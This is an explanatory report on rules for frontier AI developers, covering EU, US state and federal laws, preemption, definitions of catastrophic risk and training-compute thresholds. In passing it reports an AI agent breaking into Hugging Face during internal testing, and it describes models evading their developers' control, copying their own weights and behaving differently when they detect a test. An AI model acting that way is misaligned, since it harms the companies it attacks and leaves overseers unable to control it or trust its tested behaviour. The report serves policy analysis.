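# Rules for frontier AI developers and how far they can prevent catastrophe

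## The rules on frontier AI developers and where they stand

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies have the money and chips to build one; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The same model may draft a contract, write software and search a computer network for weaknesses, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. Legislatures have therefore begun to put duties on the companies that train these models, called frontier developers, as well as on the banks, hospitals and employers that use them. Some of these duties benefit authors whose works the companies copy, while others address catastrophic risk, the legal term for a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause mass death, mass injury or very large damage.

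By early December 2026, binding rules covering frontier developers were in force in the European Union, California, South Korea and China. New York's law was due to take effect in January 2027, and audits under Illinois's law were due to begin in 2028. The United States Congress had enacted no such law, and its members were arguing over whether a federal law should replace the state laws or build on them.

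### How developers make a frontier model, and where rules act

A developer starts by gathering data. It uses automated programs to copy text, code, images and sound from the public web (scraping), buys licences to other material, and generates some data with older models. Staff filter the collection, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Copyright duties and limits on scraping apply at this stage, before the model exists.

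The next step is pretraining. The model starts as a vast set of numbers, called weights, with random values. The developer's software takes a stretch of text, uses the weights to predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold much of what the text contained about language, code, chemistry and other subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most developed federal bill on the subject, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is why several laws require developers to describe how they protect the weights from theft.

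Pretraining consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and lawmakers use the number of these operations to decide which models to cover. Engineers estimate it with the formula operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations. That is just above 10^26, the threshold in most US frontier laws. Rules with such a threshold can apply before there is anything to test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a model of that size. The licences that legislators have proposed for large training runs would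 also apply at this point.

The developer then trains the model further. People write examples of good answers or rate the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The FRONTIER Act adds the operations used in this further training to the count. During the same months, staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities. Safety frameworks, developers' written plans for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk, matter most at this stage, as do outside audits of whether the company follows its plan.

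A developer can use a model internally to write code, run experiments or help build its successor long before any customer gets it. Outsiders see little of this use, and harm can begin during it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but their bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The state frontier laws go somewhat further by requiring the largest developers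 to address internal use in their safety frameworks.

Most developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can still change or withdraw the model after release. Others publish the weights, and after that no order to the developer can bring the copies back. Transparency reports, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks, are due at release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, the American AI Security Act, that would require a government test just before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, and it would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model. Incident reports, fines and orders to stop mostly come after something has gone wrong, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also halt training or internal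 use.

### The regimes in force or with a starting date

The European Commission gained its power to enforce the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. It may then test a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In the United States, states have passed laws before the federal government. Tam's *United States*, a survey for companies and their business partners, lists when the state laws take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal draft and finds that they all share the same basic design.

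| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Who supervises | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for models with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) also risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
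| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, filings on ownership |
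| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | State agencies, which also hold developers' filings | As in New York, with outside audits and whistleblower protection |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Risk management for the largest models, labels on AI output, a local representative for large foreign firms |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services and related rules | In force since August 2023; labelling rules since September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Security assessment and filing before launch for services that can sway public opinion, lawful training data, content controls, labels |

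These regimes have different purposes. The Chinese measures govern services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company develops and keeps to itself. The Korean act covers AI in general, with a few duties for the largest models. The three US state laws are meant mainly to address catastrophic risk. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk.

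California may soon go well beyond the rules in the table. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout development, order shutdowns in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI. They have no legal force. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also reports two recent California statutes, which set up a framework for independent verification organizations (private bodies that assess AI models for risk) and a register of AI auditors. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a piece of open advocacy, says that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations. Whether such a law would survive depends partly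 on the federal government.

### What preemption means

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a federal statute overrides a state rule when a company cannot obey both, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do. Courts decide case by case whether such a conflict exists. Congress can also write a clause that names the state laws it wants to displace, and the dispute over preempting state AI laws is mostly about the wording of such clauses.

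A clause of this kind can either replace state law or set a minimum, known in Washington as a floor. For example, the ordinary deadline for reporting a serious incident was 15 days in a federal draft of June 2026, as it is in California, but is 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the federal rule replaces state law, the 72-hour deadlines are void and no state may require a report sooner than federal law does. If it sets a floor, New York and Illinois keep their 72-hour deadlines, and the 15-day deadline applies in states with no law of their own.

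The technology industry wants a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that differing definitions and duties burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, though *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The complaint has some substance for AI law as a whole, since the association counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 alone. It is much weaker for frontier rules, because these apply only to developers that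 can pay for 10^26 operations and the states have so far largely copied one another. If California adopts its governor's plan, the differences between states will grow and the industry's case will get stronger.

On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave real conflicts to the courts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but he would let Congress regulate catastrophic risks that cross state lines. So a defender of state power may accept federal rules for frontier models if Congress writes them. A federal floor would require somebody to decide which state laws are more protective, which could be difficult when a state pairs a shorter deadline with a lower fine. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC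 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists this among the open questions.

### The federal position

In July 2025 the Senate rejected blanket preemption, voting 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" ones off from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, as Butler pointed out at the time, so the administration has had to rely on lawsuits and persuasion. These have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In Utah, Fiefia's own frontier bill cleared a House committee without dissent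 but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the bill now at the centre of the debate, began as part of a larger draft. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. The sponsors split it up because the whole bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee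 and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

As introduced, the bill would require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and outside assessment, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, section 9 would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. This clause covers a narrower range of subjects than the one in the June draft, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, now backs the bill because of that change, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. However, the clause has no expiry date, while the June version would have expired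 after three years.

A court might read "new" as sparing laws already on the books, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The compulsory independent testing in California's November plan clearly falls within the second area. But the plan's emergency shutdowns and cap on AI-built AI are in none of the three, so a developer that wanted to defeat them would have to persuade a court that they conflict with the rest of the federal act.

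In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that changes section 9 so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Her revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and at the end of November Trahan had not released the full text.

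On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released their own outline, the SAFE AI Act. It combines safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside checks with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-ranking post, is drafting a third bill with a floor.

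None of these is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin hears that preemption is "basically off the table" until then, though he names no source. In the new Congress, a federal floor for state rules looks more likely than a ceiling, but Trump could still veto it. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need at least 31 representatives and 11 senators from outside the Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain, despite support for frontier rules in both parties. Until Congress acts, the binding US safety rules for frontier developers come from state law, and the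 federal government relies on voluntary arrangements such as the testing scheme that Trump ordered in June.

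## What counts as a catastrophe, and how to judge a rule against it

A frontier AI law covers only the harms that its text defines. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act require a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on that ground. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that the government would therefore see a lot but could act only on large events. The size and kind of event that would qualify depend on a definition that Congress has mostly taken from California.

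### The definitions compared

California's SB 53, whose codified text appears in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk may come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model. All the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

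- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York first passed a different text, then replaced it. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two definitions as the same.

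The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's numbers and three routes but changes the first route in two ways. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the model's help only has to be "not publicly available" rather than expert-level, and the list of weapons includes cyber weapons. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware that shuts down a region's hospitals, with people directing every step. This would count as help with a cyber weapon under the FRONTIER Act, but SB 53 doesn't cover it because humans oversaw the attack and malware is not on its list of weapons.

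The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a numerical threshold for harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

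The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign it to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to always assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and to look for other risks.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and its Code |
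|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | No number |
| Single incident | Required | Required | Not required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Expert-level help | Help that is not publicly available | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier |
| Cyberattack | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Same, or help with a cyber weapon | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
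| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Same | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Manipulation of large populations | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

### What the definitions leave out

The American definitions do not cover harm that adds up over many incidents. If a model ran 10,000 frauds of $200,000 each with nobody watching, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the federal draft of June 2026 did not require the harm to come from a single incident, but the bill introduced in July does.

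The American texts also exclude information that anyone can get in "a substantially similar form" from another source, since a developer should not be held responsible when its model repeats a textbook. But a model can combine facts from scattered papers and correct a beginner's mistakes, and the resulting answer may exist nowhere else. A court would have to decide whether that answer is "substantially similar" to the papers. Output from another foundation model does not count as a public source, so a developer cannot excuse its own model by showing that a rival's model gives the same information.

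Gradual loss of human control is harder to fit into a definition of catastrophe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns ranging from a model quickly copying itself out of its developer's computers to slow disempowerment. If companies and ministries hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back, there is no single incident, and no model has evaded anyone. The EU wording comes closer because it covers whether humans can still direct or shut down a model, but it too applies to one model at a time and not to a society's dependence on many.

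Two smaller exclusions are lawful activity by the federal government, which includes much military use, and falls in share prices.

Some of this narrowness was a concession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share prices among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". A narrow definition still has a good argument behind it, because a company can plan for a listed danger and a court can tell whether it did. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose a broader definition in their AI Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill's definition extends to "scheming behavior" and to serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. An auditor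 would struggle to say when a model had met that definition. The EU definition has a similar weakness. It treats risk as probability combined with severity but gives no figure for either, which leaves much of the judgement to each developer.

### The main routes to catastrophe

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on these dangers, with contributions from more than 100 experts and advice from nominees of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. For biological and chemical weapons, the main worry is that a model could guide an untrained person through steps that used to require a specialist. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results do not show that novices can now build such weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report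 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making the weapons.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. According to the report, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their operations. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can break into another company without anyone telling them to. How often such attacks would reach the legal threshold is still uncertain, and depends on the target as much as on the model.

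Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that the term "loss of control" appears in SB 53, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the EU Code and company policies, but officials have no shared understanding of what it means. To cause loss of control, a model would need both the ability to escape oversight and a tendency to use that ability. The ability is partly observable, but the tendency is much harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model may behave well in a test and differently afterwards. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about whether and when active loss of control will become a significant risk, and that the damage would depend on what the system could access, such as weapons or financial systems.

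Theft of a model's weights can lead to catastrophe by the other routes. A thief can run the copy where the developer can't monitor it and train it to stop refusing to help with an attack. The developer can no longer block the user, correct the copy or switch it off. The American definitions do not list theft as a route, but the word "storage" means they cover it when the stolen model could go on to cause one of the listed harms. A model may also steal its own weights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* counts AI models among possible insider threats, and its definition of exfiltration includes a model copying its own weights.

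Automating AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. As models do more of the work of building their successors, a developer's staff may approve changes they have no time to understand. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, whereas the American definitions cover it only if it leads to one of their three kinds of conduct. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all require developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but yearly reviews are of limited use if several generations of model can appear between them.

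Regulators have no agreed way to measure most of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even weapons and cyber capability. The proposal would leave a federal testing centre to develop these methods later, together with the companies it measures.

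Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture of catastrophe is exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did, and that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in the security of the systems that attackers target. This is persuasive for biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill, whatever a model can explain. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, because an AI agent needs no laboratory and can act long before most businesses have adopted it. Better defences outside the model would help in both cases, and they do not conflict with most frontier rules.

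### Five questions to ask of a rule

Knowing the routes makes it possible to test a rule against one of them. The same five questions serve for every instrument:

1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. When does it apply?
3. What conduct does it change?
4. Who checks?
5. Who can compel correction in time?

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, to protect their model weights. As a safeguard against theft, this duty probably covers most of the weights worth stealing, but a start-up with rich investors and few customers could hold some that it doesn't cover.

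The duty rightly applies before release. However, it covers "unreleased model weights", and a lawyer might argue that a model sold through its developer's servers has been released even though its weights are still secret. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

The New York State Senate's text requires a company to describe in detail how it secures model weights against insiders and outsiders, publish the description and follow it. The text sets no minimum, so a company can comply by carrying out a weak plan. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* is far more specific. Its signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt them as appropriate, recheck access rights at least every six months, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. The Code also describes an attacker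 to defend against, equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Its glossary gives no comparable measure for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend much more.

The New York duty is weakest on checking compliance. The law requires no outside audit of whether the company follows its plan, and the company may redact the published version to protect its security. It must report the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", so the state might not learn about a stolen model until somebody had used it to hurt people. California has the same condition, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists limiting incidents to those with actual harm among the concessions to opponents. The FRONTIER Act would drop the condition and require a yearly compliance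 audit.

The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own plan for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, but a penalty can't recover a file that has already been copied. Correcting the problem in time would require an order to fix weak security before a theft, and the act's section on violations provides only for penalties. The duty therefore gives some protection against carelessness and ordinary criminals, as long as the company writes a serious plan, but probably little against a determined state.

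### When a rule pays for itself

A rule that does well on the five questions may still cost more than it saves. The simplest test is to compare its yearly cost with the yearly loss that it can be expected to prevent:

cost < reduction in yearly probability × size of the loss

Suppose a rule costs developers and the government $250 million a year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion. Dividing the yearly cost by the loss gives 0.0025, so to break even, the rule must cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.75%.

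The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.1% a year without the rule, even a perfect rule would save an expected $100 million, which is less than it costs. If the loss were $1 billion, the lowest threshold in the American laws, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance by 25 percentage points to justify its cost. If the loss were the end of humanity, almost any cost would be justified, which is why people who think there is even a small chance of it reach such different conclusions from those who do not. A full calculation would also put a value on lives and count the benefits lost when a useful model is delayed.

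The FRONTIER Act would write a similar comparison into law. Licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

There is no record of past disasters involving frontier models from which to estimate these probabilities. Analysts instead multiply guesses about how likely someone is to attempt an attack, get useful help from a model, build the weapon and use it successfully. If two analysts differ by a factor of three on each of these four steps, always in the same direction, their results differ by a factor of 81. Experience corrects such estimates slowly. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the probability of a decade without one is about 90%, and if the yearly chance is 0.75%, it is about 93%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore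 provide almost no evidence about whether the rule in the example had worked.

### What experts think would work

Without such data, researchers have asked specialists which measures they expect to help. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination about 27 measures drawn from the literature. Three measures stood out: incident reports combined with the sharing of security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas the survey covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

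The survey can help decide where to look first, but it doesn't provide the numbers needed for the break-even formula, because a respondent who agrees that audits are effective has not said whether they would cut a risk by a tenth or by half. Loss of control was not among the four risk areas. The experts also answered before any of the American frontier laws existed, so they judged types of measure rather than the versions that legislatures later passed. For instance, they rated incident reports highly, but may not think as well of a law that doesn't require a developer to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt.

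## Deciding which developers a rule covers

Legislators have to decide which developers a frontier AI law covers before anyone knows what those developers' models can do. A law that covers too few may miss a company that builds a dangerous model, while one that covers too many makes universities and start-ups file paperwork that a regulator with a small staff has to spend its time reading. Most legislatures have used a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which duties apply. Several have added a test of the developer's revenue or spending.

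### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the EU uses training compute to identify general-purpose models. The AI Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can perform, but nobody can write a complete list of those tasks. Training compute avoids this problem because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that the developer can calculate. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

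Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before they can test its abilities, because they reserve chips and plan large training runs months ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to make this estimate before training starts. A developer that finds its model will pass the EU's upper threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has barely begun.

Finally, large amounts of compute are expensive, so most companies fall outside the law without needing an exemption. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, and in a large training run it might average 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that run costs $140 million and a run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million, though newer chips do the same work for less.

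Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They point out that compute correlates with capability and that outsiders can check a developer's figure, and they conclude that it is the best first filter available. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and closer examination, and the results determine which safeguards a model needs. Because the threshold only triggers this examination, it can flag some harmless models and still be useful, so the more serious objections concern the dangerous models it misses.

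### The thresholds in force and proposed

| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, if the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | The law presumes that the model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced |
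| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original model's compute | The company that modified it takes on a provider's duties |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Same |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Risk-management duties can apply |

The Commission's draft guidelines set the lowest threshold at 10^22 operations. The Commission raised it after finding that the smaller models on its list came from academic groups and research non-profits. It also allows exceptions, so a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as a general-purpose model even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

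The EU threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot rely on safeguards added to the model. Because the most advanced models keep improving, an argument that fails now may succeed in two years. In the American laws, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, however dangerous it is.

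### How to estimate a model's compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training text can use the formula introduced earlier, in which parameters are the model's weights:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

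The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU threshold for systemic risk, but only 38% of California's threshold for a frontier model. Because Meta released the model before the EU duties began in August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply with them.

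A second method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Meta reported that training the model took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, this gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% more than the first method's estimate. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change whether Llama is covered, but it could for a model near the threshold. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore tells developers below the threshold to keep tracking their compute during training.

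For sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, the formula counts only "active" parameters, the ones that each token passes through. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion of them. It would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and about 340 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The first amount is within normal practice, since two of the small models that the Commission examined were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. The second is nearly ten times what those models used. On pretraining alone, Mistral's model could fall on either side of the EU threshold but would stay far below the American one.

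### What the count misses

The formula describes pretraining, but developers now obtain much of a model's ability in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, each token that the model learns from takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, more than four times what the formula gives. The Commission says developers must count samples of private synthetic data even if they discard them, and its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The FRONTIER Act includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether discarded attempts count, so two developers could reasonably interpret it differently and report very different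 totals.

Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. Suppose a company trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating the teacher's tokens takes another 8 × 10^23. The total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, although the teacher's own training compute was well above it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to deal with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

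A developer can train a capable sparse model while staying below the threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. A month later the company used it as the basis for R1, which roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests.

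No compute threshold in these laws counts the operations a model performs once it is in use. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run thousands of copies on the same problem and keep the best result. Ten thousand attempts of a million tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, take about 2 × 10^21 operations. That is far less than training takes, but it may be enough to find a software flaw that a single attempt would miss. A customer with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model than its developer saw in testing.

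A more capable model can even take less compute to train than a less capable one. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, think that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. They think the company got better returns from further training of a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. OpenAI would be a frontier developer under the American laws in either case, but the compute used for each model still matters. The safety framework in the FRONTIER Act has to apply to each "frontier model", so a company could leave its best model out of the framework if training it took slightly less than 10^26 operations.

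Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. If governments do use thresholds, she wants them adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk in an index. DeepSeek and GPT-5 support her argument for models within about a factor of ten of a threshold, but they do not show that compute has stopped mattering. Nobody has built a model that rivals the best of its time using a thousandth of the compute set by the American threshold, and a filter that excludes such small models still saves regulators a great deal of work.

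### Cheaper training and the direction of the threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of almost three each year. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is:

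years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, that drop will take about 1.3 years. A model at the threshold of the American laws would then have successors that match its abilities with a tenth of the computation, and no American frontier law would cover them.

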